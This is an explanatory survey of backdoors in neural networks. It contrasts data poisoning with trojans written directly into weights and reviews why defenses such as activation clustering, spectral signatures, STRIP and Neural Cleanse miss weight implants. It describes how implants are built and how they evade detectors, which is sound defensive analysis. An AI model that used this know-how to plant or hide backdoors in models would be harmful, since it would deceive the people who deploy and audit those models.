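# Why backdoor defenses built for poisoned training miss trojans written directly into a model's weights

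## How backdoors get into a model and what each defense assumes

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behavior in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model performs normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. In the first experiments with backdoors in neural networks, in 2017, researchers added tampered examples to the training data. Most defenses developed since then look for traces that this kind of training leaves.

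An attacker can also add a backdoor after training. A trained neural network is a file of numbers, and anyone who can write to the file can change them. A supplier can therefore edit a backdoor into a well-behaved model, leaving no tampered training data to find. Few organizations can rule this out. Most download models from public collections such as Hugging Face or pay a cloud service to train them, so someone else has handled the file first.

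### A small example

One example is a network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is a gray image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Every pixel feeds each of 32 neurons, and every neuron feeds ten outputs, one per digit. The network's answer is the digit with the highest output.

A weight is the number by which a connection multiplies the signal passing along it. Each neuron and each output also adds its own constant, called the bias. This network has 25,450 weights and biases in total, and the word "weights" usually covers both. An activation is the value a neuron produces for a given input. It is the sum of the neuron's weighted incoming signals and its bias, or zero if that sum is negative. Activations change from image to image while the weights stay fixed. A neuron whose activation is zero contributes nothing to the answer for that image.

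Training is the search for good values for a model's weights. The trainer starts with random weights, runs labeled images through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows with the size of the errors. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent changes each weight slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this many thousands of times. If a neuron is inactive on an image, the gradient for its weights is zero, so that image contributes nothing to their update. This matters when a defender tries to remove a backdoor through further training. Fine-tuning resumes the same process on a finished model, usually with less data and for a shorter time. A checkpoint is a saved file of the weights.

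Now suppose that the network has a backdoor, and that its trigger is a patch of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner. A triggered image x′ is the original image x with the patch pasted over it:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Here Δ is the trigger pattern and m is a mask, equal to 1 on the pixels the trigger covers and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker has picked 0 as the target class, the model classifies a clearly written 7 with the trigger patch in its corner as 0, and does the same with a 3 or an 8. Without the patch, the model still classifies the 7 correctly.

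Two figures describe how well this works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs the model gets right, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) put a backdoor into a network of just this size. On the 10,000 test images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell from 96.49% to 95.51%, or 98 more mistakes, and the attack success rate was 100%. Someone who received the altered network without the earlier score would see nothing strange in 95.51%.

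An attack success rate should be compared with how often a clean model gives the target answer. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, exclude images of the target class because a clean classifier would give the target answer on those anyway. Not all researchers exclude them. Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, ran triggered inputs through clean models to measure how often they gave the target answer. The rate was 10.31% for a ten-class image classifier, about what chance predicts, 50.73% for a two-way movie-review classifier, and 59.78% for a two-way classifier of census records. A 98% success rate is therefore less impressive on the census model than on an image model with a thousand classes.

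### Learned backdoors and written ones

In poisoned training, the attacker plants the backdoor through the training process. Guo and colleagues describe the experiment that started the field, in which Gu and colleagues stamped a small pattern on digit images and relabeled them as the target class. When about one in ten training images had been altered, the trigger worked more than 99% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.17%. In a face-recognition experiment from the same year, which used black-framed glasses as the trigger, poisoning roughly one training example in 10,000 was enough for a success rate above 90%.

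The training itself is unremarkable. It looks for the weights θ that minimize

Σ L(f_θ(x), y) + Σ L(f_θ(x′), t)

where L is the loss on one example and f_θ is the network with weights θ. The left-hand sum runs over clean examples with their correct labels y, the right-hand sum over poisoned examples with the target class t. An attacker who controls the training program can also leave the data clean and tamper with the formula. Either way the attacker states what the network should do, and gradient descent settles how: which neurons come to respond to the trigger, how strongly, and what else they respond to. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that this often has side effects that the attacker did not want, such as a general lean toward certain wrong answers, or extra patterns that also set off the backdoor. A defender can look for side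 effects of that sort.

In a weight implant, the attacker skips poisoned training and directly changes some of a finished model's weights, choosing the neurons, strengths and thresholds. Trained networks have many parts that can be changed with little loss of accuracy. Hong and colleagues disabled an image network's filters one at a time (a filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image to detect one local pattern). For about 90% of the filters, the loss of accuracy was under 5%.

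Defenses for poisoned training rely on gradient descent storing backdoors in roughly the same way each time. A backdoor written directly into the weights may be stored that way too, but there is no reason to expect it. The basic version of the implant by Cao and colleagues sits in neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, and one of the older removal methods targets those neurons. Direct editing therefore does not automatically defeat every check, but it lets the attacker control properties that the defender had treated as fixed.

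The field was slow to take this route seriously. Guo and colleagues knew of half a dozen methods that alter weights or architecture directly, but left them out of their review because they considered them inflexible and of "limited interest". Their point about flexibility was fair and still applies to some attacks. For example, Cao and colleagues can choose where on the image their trigger goes, but the model's existing weights determine its pattern. The results below make the lack of interest harder to defend.

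### What the recipient has to work with

Someone checking a delivered model usually has its weights, and can run any input through it and read every activation. Guo and colleagues call a defense with this access white-box. A black-box defense uses only the model's inputs and outputs, which are all a customer has when using the model through an online service.

Most recipients also have at least a clean test set, which they use to confirm the accuracy the supplier promised, and some have additional clean data for detecting or removing backdoors. The amount of additional data matters because several defenses train on it.

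The recipient may also have a reference checkpoint, a trusted copy of the model from which the suspect model supposedly comes. Whether they can get one depends on how the tampering happened, and researchers who build implants assume different scenarios. Cao and colleagues assume an attacker downloads a public model, edits it and republishes it, so the original is still available for comparison. Lv and colleagues assume an insider at a model marketplace alters a model and puts it back on offer, so a buyer would need a copy from before the swap. Hong and colleagues assume a customer pays an outside firm to train a model, in which case the attacker may have the only clean version that ever existed.

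*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes tampering after delivery, in which malware on the user's machine alters a model that arrived clean. The recipient probably has a good reference, the file as delivered. But even a thorough inspection at delivery would have found nothing, so only a check at the time of use can help.

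The defender doesn't have the training data, which the developer may have good reasons to withhold, for instance when it consists of patient files or financial records. The defender also doesn't know the trigger, the target class, or whether the model has a backdoor at all. The target class is easier to find than the trigger because a defender can try every class in turn, ten for digits and a thousand for ImageNet, the large photo collection on which many image models train. There are too many possible triggers to try them all. A 4 by 4 patch of black or white pixels has 65,536 possible patterns at each position, and a real trigger may be larger, colored, or a faint overlay on the whole picture.

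Guo and colleagues group defenses by whether they act on the training set, the model, or the inputs the model receives in use. Screening the training set requires access to it, so only whoever ran the training can do it. If that person is the attacker, the recipient has to examine the model or monitor its inputs.

A detector should be scored on clean models as well as backdoored ones. Its true-positive rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean models it flags by mistake. The distinguishing advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector that flags every model catches every backdoor but also scores 0. Experiments on implants often report only the detection rate on backdoored models. A rate near zero is enough to show that the detector fails, but a high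 rate is weak evidence that it works unless it was also tested on clean models.

### Four test cases

Four studies provide most of the evidence on how these defenses perform against backdoors that did not come from ordinary poisoning. The attacks they test still use training to different degrees. This matters because when a defense fails against a trained backdoor, direct editing is not the reason.

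Lv and colleagues' method, data-free injection, requires the weights of a finished model but no data from its task. They fine-tune the model on poisoned examples of unrelated data, such as celebrity faces for a model that recognizes objects or forest-cover records for one that classifies census answers. Strictly, this is poisoned training rather than a weight implant, because gradient descent still determines how the network stores the trigger. They tested the method on eight datasets and nine models, and theirs is the only work of the four to go beyond images. The models include GPT-2, an early language model used here as a two-way classifier of movie reviews, and TabNet, a model for tabular data.

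On the classification tasks, the attack success rate ranged from 94.46% for traffic signs to 100%. The effect on clean accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.03 points to a loss of 1.98. The method also works on models that don't classify. A network that redraws pictures of clothing produced the attacker's chosen picture whenever the trigger was present, with a similarity score of 0.94 out of 1.

Part of the training objective keeps the altered model's outputs close to the original's, on the real task as well as on the substitute data. For the classifiers, the cosine similarity between the two models' output scores was between 0.938 and 0.998, where 1 means that the scores point in the same direction. A recipient who compares the two models on ordinary inputs will therefore see small differences of the kind that any further training might cause.

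For a defender, though, the most important detail is that this backdoor was trained in using foreign data. Lv and colleagues suspect that its internal form therefore differs from that of ordinary poisoned backdoors, which would explain why a detector trained on the ordinary kind has trouble with it. They do not test this. For judging weight implants, the study is most useful as a control, because it changes the data but still uses training to insert the backdoor.

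Qi and colleagues also use training, but they train a tiny separate network, usually a single neuron or channel wide at every layer, to give a large output when the trigger is present and almost none otherwise. They then overwrite a strip of the victim with this network, which is why they call the method subnet replacement. The attack is a weight implant because nobody trains the victim on poisoned data, although the inserted strip was itself trained by gradient descent.

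The attacker must know the victim's architecture and be able to write to the model, but doesn't need to know the existing weights. The stated threat model requires only a small number of unlabeled samples, but Qi and colleagues used more data in their experiments. They trained the small network on the full training sets for CIFAR-10 (small color photos in ten classes) and a face-recognition task, and on part of the ImageNet training set, about 20,000 images in one case. It remains unclear how well the method works with only a few samples.

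For CIFAR-10, they attacked ten separately trained models of each of four architectures. For ImageNet, they overwrote ten randomly chosen strips in each of three standard pretrained networks, one strip per trial. The median attack success rate was above 99% for every architecture on both datasets. The loss in accuracy varied widely and was smaller in wider networks. VGG-16, which is wide, lost a median of 0.24 percentage points on CIFAR-10, where the implant took up less than 0.05% of its capacity, and 1.28 on ImageNet. ResNet-101 lost 5.68 points on ImageNet. MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones, lost 9.37 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.56 on ImageNet, and in the worst single trial its accuracy fell from 71.88% to 38.97%.

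Measuring accuracy can therefore alert the recipient to a backdoor in a compact network, provided they know what the accuracy should be, but it can't do so for a wide one. Triggers can also be physical. In a test with 28 photographs of real scenes, where the trigger was a printed or displayed picture somewhere in view, the backdoor worked in 75% of them. It lowered clean accuracy by about six points.

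Subnet replacement overwrites stored values, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a file integrity check, which compares the file with a trusted record of it, easily detects this. They add that few practitioners run one. They also showed two ways to alter the model while a program loads it into memory, leaving the file on disk untouched. A match is therefore good evidence that the file is unchanged, but somewhat weaker evidence that the running model is unchanged.

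Hong and colleagues handcraft backdoors by editing a model's weights with a fixed procedure, without training them against a loss function. The attack requires the weights and between 50 and 250 sample inputs, which it uses to measure how much each neuron matters and how differently it responds when the trigger is present. In the CIFAR-10 and face experiments, an optimizer also adjusts the trigger to suit the network, but it doesn't change the weights.

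They tested four datasets: MNIST, street-level photos of house numbers, CIFAR-10, and faces of public figures. One of the four networks was fully connected, like the digit reader above, and the other three were convolutional, meaning they were built from filters. Every backdoor they report had an attack success rate of at least 96% and lowered clean accuracy by at most about 3 points. The face recognizer's clean accuracy rose from 98% to 99%. On CIFAR-10, poisoned training needed at least 1,000 examples to match the handcrafted method's results with 50.

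Cao and colleagues later reran the method on MNIST for comparison. They gave it 10,000 images, far more than it is supposed to need, and got a success rate of 94.59% with a loss of 1.2 points. The success rate is slightly below the 96% floor, which suggests that results depend somewhat on who does the crafting, though the difference matters little to a defender.

An attacker who handcrafts a backdoor chooses which neurons carry it. A defense may assume that backdoors use a certain kind of neuron, such as those that clean inputs rarely activate. Hong and colleagues knew of that assumption and put their backdoors in other neurons. Attackers can evade any rule about a backdoor's location in the same way once the rule is public. How well this works depends on knowing the defense in advance, so an attacker who guessed wrong about the recipient's checks would be less protected.

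DFBA, the implant of Cao and colleagues, requires no data or training, only the model's weights. A short formula gives the trigger pattern, so the attacker doesn't have to search for one. The edit takes less than a second on an ordinary processor, so in principle someone could backdoor a great many public models in an afternoon. The fine-tuning of Lv and colleagues takes from about a minute to two hours per model.

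Cao and colleagues tested their attack on five datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet) with six networks, ranging from a small digit classifier to ResNet-101. The attack success rate was 100% in all ten combinations. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on the four smaller datasets and by 2.62 and 2.68 points on ImageNet. They attribute the larger drop to ImageNet's difficulty, because their method takes over randomly chosen neurons, and on a harder task those neurons are more likely to have been useful.

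DFBA's backdoor runs through one neuron or filter per layer and almost never activates on clean images. Cao and colleagues found one activation in 185,260 trials with clean test images across the ten combinations they tested, while every image with the trigger activated it. When the backdoor is inactive, the network computes exactly what it would without those neurons, and a network without them is clean. Tests that only run clean data through the model therefore have nothing to detect, and fine-tuning on clean data doesn't train those neurons because they receive no gradient while inactive.

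A backdoor neuron that clean inputs never activate is easy to find and remove, as Cao and colleagues concede. Against defenses that remove neurons, they used an adapted version in which clean inputs also activate the backdoor's neurons, though much more weakly than triggered inputs do. The two versions have different properties, so their successes should not be combined as if one backdoor had achieved them all.

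These four studies deal almost entirely with image classifiers, most of them small by today's standards. Cao and colleagues list language models and transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, as future work. The reasoning about assumptions also applies to language models, but the reported success rates and accuracy losses may not. The closest experiment is the one by Lv and colleagues on GPT-2, which used a backdoor that came from training.

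### What each defense takes for granted

Some defenses assume the backdoor came from poisoned training data, so they fail when there are no poisoned examples to find. Others rely on what a trigger does, and these can still work when the backdoor is written directly into the weights. The trigger must still make the model assign nearly any input to the target class, and a pattern with that much influence on the output may be detectable when it appears in an input. Qi and colleagues found, for example, that some input filters may be effective against their implant as long as the trigger is a fixed patch.

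The contested assumptions are about the size of the trigger and where the backdoor sits in the model. They only reflect the attacks that researchers happened to study. Poisoned training doesn't require a small trigger, and Neural Cleanse, the standard method of searching for triggers by optimization, has trouble with large ones however the backdoor got in. Some of the apparent advantage of weight implants is therefore due to the age of the defenses. But immunity to training on clean data is a real advantage, because an attacker can set the weights so that clean inputs never activate the backdoor, and poisoned training doesn't guarantee this.

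Unlike the other defenses, comparing a model with a reference checkpoint requires no assumptions about triggers. If the two files should be identical, any difference indicates a problem, whether it came from poisoned training, a weight implant or a damaged download. However, not every recipient can get a reference checkpoint.

A "no" in the last column of the table means that an attacker can break the assumption, though a particular implant may still satisfy it.

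| Defense | What it needs | What it assumes about a learned trigger | Does this hold for a weight implant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data, including activation clustering (grouping training examples by the activations that they cause) | The training data and, for clustering, the trained model | Poisoned examples are in the data and differ from the rest | No. There are no poisoned examples in the model's training data |
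| Trigger inversion (searching by optimization for an input change that forces a given output) | Weights and clean data | The trigger is small, and a search that starts from clean inputs can reach it | No. The attacker sets the size, and a backdoor that is silent on clean inputs gives the search no gradient to follow |
| Fine-pruning (removing neurons that are quiet on clean inputs, then training briefly on clean data) | Weights and clean data | The backdoor sits in neurons that clean inputs leave quiet | It depends. Yes for the basic DFBA; no for the handcrafted backdoors of Hong and colleagues |
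| Fine-tuning on clean data | Weights, clean data and computing power | Further training changes the weights that the backdoor uses | No, if clean inputs do not activate the backdoor's neurons |
| Meta-classifier (a classifier trained on many clean and backdoored models to label a new one) | A large stock of example models; access to the suspect's outputs | New backdoors resemble those in the stock and affect the outputs on the test queries | No. An implant can take a form that the stock does not contain |
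| Statistics on the weights | Weights | Planting the backdoor leaves unusually large or oddly distributed values | Not reliably. Hong and colleagues kept their edits within each layer's normal range |
| Filtering inputs in use | The inputs as they arrive, some of them with the trigger | The trigger dominates the output, often from one small region | In part. It concerns the trigger's effect, not its origin, but complex triggers weaken it |
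| Comparison with a reference checkpoint | A trusted copy of the original weights | Nothing about the trigger; only that the copy is clean and is the true original | Yes for an exact copy. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes weights, and then a difference alone proves nothing |

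## Looking for poisoned examples and unusual activations

Activation clustering searches a training set for poisoned examples by comparing the activations each example causes in a trained model. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues developed it in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) for organizations that train their own models on data they cannot vet, such as customer reviews or crowdsourced labels.

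Suppose an attacker adds airplane photos containing the trigger to a training set and labels them "bird". The trained network classifies both these photos and real bird photos as "bird", but for different reasons. A real bird photo activates neurons that respond to birds, while a poisoned photo activates neurons that respond to airplanes and to the trigger. This difference should be visible in the last hidden layer, the final set of neurons before the outputs.

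The defender trains the network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it and records the activations in that layer. From here on, the defender handles each class separately. Each example's activations form a list of numbers, often so long that distances between lists are a poor guide to similarity. The defender therefore compresses each list to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, a standard technique for finding a few underlying signals in many measurements.

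Next, an algorithm called k-means splits the class in two. It places two center points, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. K-means returns two groups whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender has to judge whether the split separates poisoned examples from clean ones.

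### A class with and without poison

If a "bird" class contains 5,000 real bird photos and 500 poisoned airplane photos, successful clustering splits it into groups of about 5,000 and 500 images, or 91% and 9% of the class. A defender who assumes that an attacker could have poisoned at most 15% of the class would then flag the smaller group.

Without the 500 poisoned photos, the class has no such division, and k-means splits the bird photos into two groups. The clean classes that Chen and colleagues tested split in ratios between nearly even and 30 to 70. If this class split similarly, the smaller group would have at least 1,500 images, or 30% of the class, far above the 15% cutoff.

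The defender can also measure how well the groups separate. For each example, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the other group. The silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over the class. It is close to 1 for two compact groups that lie far apart and close to 0 for groups that run into each other.

In an experiment with nearly the same proportions as the bird example, Chen and colleagues added a nonsense word to positive movie reviews and labeled them negative. Clustering split the negative class into groups of 4,798 and 479 reviews, with a silhouette score of 0.30. Without poison, the same class split 56% to 44% and scored 0.07. But two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10, below the highest clean score of 0.11.

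In a slower check that proved more reliable, the defender retrains the model without one of the groups and has the new model classify the examples left out. The new model mostly gives clean examples the label they already had, but assigns poisoned ones to the class they came from. In the movie-review test, it classified 95% of the excluded poisoned group as positive.

On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the network's activations sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.61% correctly, so the method depends on a network that has already learned to respond to the trigger. Guo and colleagues note that even with such a network, a trigger as subtle as one changed pixel in a CIFAR-10 image can leave poisoned and clean examples too close together to separate.

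### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same difference in activations but rank the examples instead of dividing them into groups. For each class, the defender subtracts the average activation vector r̄ from every example's vector r_i. The top singular vector v is the direction in which the results vary most. Each example's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

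τ_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)²

Poisoned examples affect v because they are all shifted in a similar direction from the clean ones. If they make up a share ε of the class and their average lies a distance D from the clean average, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between the averages. When D is large enough, v points roughly along that line and the poisoned examples get the highest scores.

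Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all of the two groups if D² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. In the bird example, ε is 500/5,500, or 1/11, so the condition requires the averages to be at least √66σ (about 8.1σ) apart. The condition is sufficient and its constants are loosely chosen, so the method may work at smaller distances.

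The defender then removes the highest-scoring examples from each class and retrains from scratch. The number removed is 1.5 times the maximum the attacker could have poisoned, so if that maximum is 500, each class loses 750 images. This includes clean classes, because the procedure has no step for deciding whether a class is clean.

In a test with 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, the scores clearly separated the two kinds, but the same calculation on raw pixels did not. The singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613 when poisoned airplanes joined a class of birds, and from 1,017 to 1,884 when poisoned cars joined a class of cats. Retraining after the removal brought the success rate of the triggers, some of which were single pixels, to within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

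### Why there is nothing to find after a weight implant

Both methods find poisoned examples in a training set, and a weight implant doesn't add any. Qi and colleagues did train the small network they insert on triggered images, but an attacker keeps those images, so the victim's training set stays clean.

Suppose the supplier of a bird classifier with an implanted trojan hands over the complete, genuine training set. The recipient runs the 5,000 photos through the delivered model, clusters the activations and gets two large, overlapping groups. The recipient correctly concludes that the photos are clean, but this result can't show whether someone edited the weights after training.

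If clustering overlooks a poisoned photo in the training data, a better distance measure might expose it. No improvement in clustering can expose a trojan written directly into the weights, because the data contains no poisoned photo to find. As a test for these implants, the method would flag clean and implanted models at about the same rate, giving it a distinguishing advantage of about zero. A pass should therefore not make a recipient any more confident in the weights.

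The inventors of both methods excluded this situation. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot touch the training process or the final model, and Tran and colleagues assume that the user trains the model. Hong and colleagues didn't test their handcrafted backdoors against defenses of this kind because a backdoor added after training evades them automatically. Newer versions still start by training a model on the suspect data, as *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) does when it applies the method to models of program code.

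Backdoors made by poisoning the training can have this advantage too. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *STRIP* that a supplier who poisons the training is very unlikely to give the customer the poisoned examples. A recipient who did get the genuine training data could retrain from scratch and discard the delivered weights, along with any implant in them, without needing clustering.

### Clustering the inputs that arrive in use

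A recipient could instead cluster the inputs that the model receives once it is in use. Qi and colleagues accept that activation clustering can apply there if some inputs contain the trigger, but they give no results. Their implant should be a favorable case for this method, because activation clustering uses the last hidden layer, where the implant's neuron is meant to stay inactive on clean inputs and respond strongly to the trigger.

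The difficulty is that there may be very few triggered inputs. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, poison made up at least 9% of the class, but an attacker needs only one successful attempt to get past a face-recognition lock. Among 5,000 inputs with the same predicted class, k-means is unlikely to give a single input its own group, and the lock will already have opened by the time anyone runs the analysis.

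In the closest available experiment, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to sets of validation images, some containing triggered images. The backdoors were weaknesses found in ordinary models, and nobody had planted them. The method did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of set. Their silhouette scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered images. A planted backdoor with its own neuron may separate more clearly, so this is stronger evidence about the method's reliability on new inputs than about its ability to detect implants.

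### STRIP

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", checks one input at a time while the model is in use. It relies on the trigger overriding everything else in the picture. When STRIP blends a clean photo of an 8 with photos of other digits, the model's answer usually changes with the second digit, but if the 8 carries a trigger for class 7, the model may answer 7 for every blend.

For each incoming image, the defender makes N blends with randomly chosen clean images, typically 100, and runs them all through the model. The score is the average entropy of the predictions:

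H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives class i for blend n. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and reaches about 3.32 when it considers ten classes equally likely. The formula measures the model's uncertainty about each blend, which is not quite the same as variety among its answers. A clean image whose blends all produced confident but different answers would also score near 0 and raise a false alarm.

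STRIP flags images whose entropy falls below a threshold, which the defender can set using only clean images. For a 1% false-positive rate, they measure the entropy of clean images and choose the value that 1% of them fall below. The method needs no training set, trigger or access to the weights, so in principle it can catch a weight implant as easily as a learned backdoor. But it can't show that a model is clean at delivery, because the recipient has no triggered inputs to test.

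Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on ordinary poisoned models. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, it missed none of the triggered images in CIFAR-10 or a traffic-sign dataset, and 1.85% in the harder of two tests on handwritten digits. It also worked against a faint cartoon trigger covering the entire picture. Checking a traffic sign with ten blends added about 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds.

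STRIP is much weaker against triggers that work only on certain classes, because blending in an image from another class can break the effect. Gao and colleagues tested such a backdoor and concluded that a defender would need examples of triggered inputs to detect it. They also tested a model trained to give uncertain answers on blends of triggered images. Triggered and clean images then had similar entropies, but the entropies of clean images were above 3.0, far higher than usual, so the defender could still tell something was wrong with the model.

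Gao and colleagues suggest adapting the idea to text by replacing random words and checking whether the prediction stays the same. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends STRIP to other kinds of data, but the method still requires the trigger to work on any input.

### How input filters did on the implants

Writing a backdoor into a model's weights did not help it evade STRIP in a test by Qi and colleagues. They ran STRIP on two CIFAR-10 networks, one with their implant and one with an ordinary poisoned backdoor, using 2,000 clean images and the same images with the trigger. At a 10% false-positive rate, STRIP caught 89.25% of the triggered images on the implanted model and 81.70% on the poisoned one. The distinguishing advantage, computed over images instead of models, was 0.79 for the implant and 0.72 for the poisoned backdoor.

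The result held for a fixed patch, but detection fell heavily when the trigger was a physical object, a photo filter or a pattern blended over the whole image. Qi and colleagues give no figures for these cases. False positives are also a practical problem. If 10 of 10,000 inputs carry the trigger, STRIP at this setting catches about nine of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Someone would have to review those alarms, or the system would have to reject a tenth of its legitimate inputs.

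Lv and colleagues got the opposite result with their data-free injection, which plants the backdoor by training on unrelated data. With its default settings, STRIP accepted 96.05% of the triggered images on a CIFAR-10 model as clean. They do not report how many clean images it flagged. So STRIP caught most triggered images for a backdoor written into the weights but missed nearly all of them for one that came from training. The two experiments used different networks and triggers, and neither explains the gap. They do show that how a backdoor got into a model poorly predicts whether STRIP will catch it.

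Lv and colleagues also tested two filters that try to locate the trigger with Grad-CAM, a technique that marks the image regions with the most influence on the model's answer. The first, SentiNet, treats a small region with unusual influence as a likely trigger. Across 200 triggered images, the marked region covered more than 30% of the trigger in 44.0% of cases and more than 60% in 36.5%. The second, Februus, cuts out the marked region and fills the gap with generated content. It reduced the attack success rate from 99.25% to 43.13%, but Grad-CAM often marked the wrong part of the image, and clean accuracy fell from 89.97% to 46.61%, which makes the model useless.

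The comparison has no STRIP result for DFBA, the backdoor that Cao and colleagues implant without data or training, but DFBA's design suggests that STRIP may miss it. STRIP requires the backdoor to keep working after blending, which alters the trigger's pixels. DFBA's backdoor neuron is so selective that it almost never activates on clean images, and it may not activate on an altered trigger either. If it doesn't, the model would treat the blends as ordinary images, and STRIP would accept the original.

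## Reconstructing the trigger by optimization

STRIP needs a triggered input, which a recipient checking a new model doesn't have. In trigger inversion, the defender tries to produce one by starting with clean inputs and using optimization to search for a small change that makes the model output a particular class. If a much smaller change works for one class than for the others, the model probably has a backdoor.

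The standard method is *Neural Cleanse* (2019), in which Wang, Yao and colleagues applied this idea to image classifiers. Its threat model includes attackers who modify the finished model, whom the threat model for activation clustering had excluded. Detecting weight implants is therefore part of the method's stated purpose.

Defenses that reconstruct the trigger look for the smallest change to an image that makes the model give a particular answer. Making a clean digit classifier read every 3, 7 and 8 as a 0 takes many altered pixels. If the model has a backdoor with 0 as its target class, pasting in the trigger is enough. The smallest change that makes the model read every image as a 0 therefore can't be larger than the trigger, however the backdoor got into the model. To detect the backdoor, the defender also needs this change to be much smaller than the one required for any other class,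 which depends on the attacker having chosen a small trigger.

### One search for each class

The search uses the same formula for a triggered image as before, x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ, but now the mask m and the pattern Δ are unknown. Mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a pixel can be partly covered. This lets gradient descent adjust the mask in small steps. (Words don't change in small steps, so searches for text triggers work differently.)

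For a candidate target class t, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

Σ L(f_θ(x′), t) + λ · |m|

where the sum runs over the defender's clean images and |m| is the sum of all the mask values. The first term is small when the model answers t for the altered images. The second term penalizes large masks, and λ sets the balance between the two. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the candidate trigger works on more than 99% of the images. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

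The defender repeats the search for every class, because the target class is unknown. On a face recognizer with 1,283 people, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, or 5.2 hours in total. A shortcut reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping all the searches early, then completing only the 100 most suspicious and 100 others chosen at random for comparison. For the largest models tested, the full procedure could take up to 17 days.

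### The anomaly index

Each search returns a mask, and the defender compares their sizes. Suppose that the ten searches on a digit reader give these:

12, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 65, 68, 70

The median is 60.5. The distances from the median, in order of size, are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5, 7.5, 8.5, 9.5 and 48.5. The median of these distances is 5, and its name is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of a mask of size s is

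|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The smallest mask has an anomaly index of 48.5 / 7.413, or about 6.5. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, because an unusually large mask only means that the class is hard to reach.

If the 12 were 50 instead, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the distance would fall to 10.5 and the index to about 1.4, so the model would pass. With the other nine masks unchanged, the cutoff is about 45.7, so Neural Cleanse would flag a mask of 45 but accept one of 46.

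Using medians keeps an outlier from distorting the statistics used to detect it. With the mean and the ordinary standard deviation, the mask of 12 would score only about 2.8, because it would lower the mean and inflate the standard deviation.

The threshold of 2 is not especially strict. If a clean model's mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of classes would fall that far below the median, so a clean model with ten classes would have roughly a one-in-five chance of a false alarm. Real mask sizes may not be normally distributed, so a defender should measure the actual false alarm rate by running the method on known clean models of the same kind.

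### Results on trained backdoors

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four came from ordinary poisoned training, with a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two were face recognizers from an earlier attack, whose inventors had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons and then retrained the model. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2.

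The method also identified the target class every time, although it wrongly flagged 23 other classes in the 1,283-person face recognizer and one in another model. Those mistakes matter little to someone deciding whether to reject a model that has a backdoor.

For the poisoned models, the reconstructed triggers appeared in the same place as the originals and looked roughly similar. The digit reader's trigger was a 4-by-4-pixel square (mask size 16), and the search found a version of size 12. The results for the two retrained face recognizers were stranger. One had a trigger of size 3,481, but the search found a working pattern of size 311 elsewhere in the image. Retraining had created this smaller trigger as a side effect, and it made the backdoor easier to detect.

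### Four assumptions

Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the trigger on a traffic-sign model, the reconstructed mask grew too. Once the trigger exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the target class no longer stood out. This limit depends on how much an image must change to be misclassified as one of the other classes. It was 39% of the image for the large face recognizer but only 18% for handwritten digits.

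Detection also requires a trigger that works almost every time, because the search looks for a pattern that succeeds on more than 99% of images. If the real trigger succeeds on 93%, the search has to add pixels to reach that threshold, and the larger mask stands out less. A trigger that works only on images from certain classes causes a similar problem. Wang and colleagues handle that case by searching every pair of source and target classes, which caught the one such backdoor they tested. For ten digits, this takes 90 searches instead of ten.

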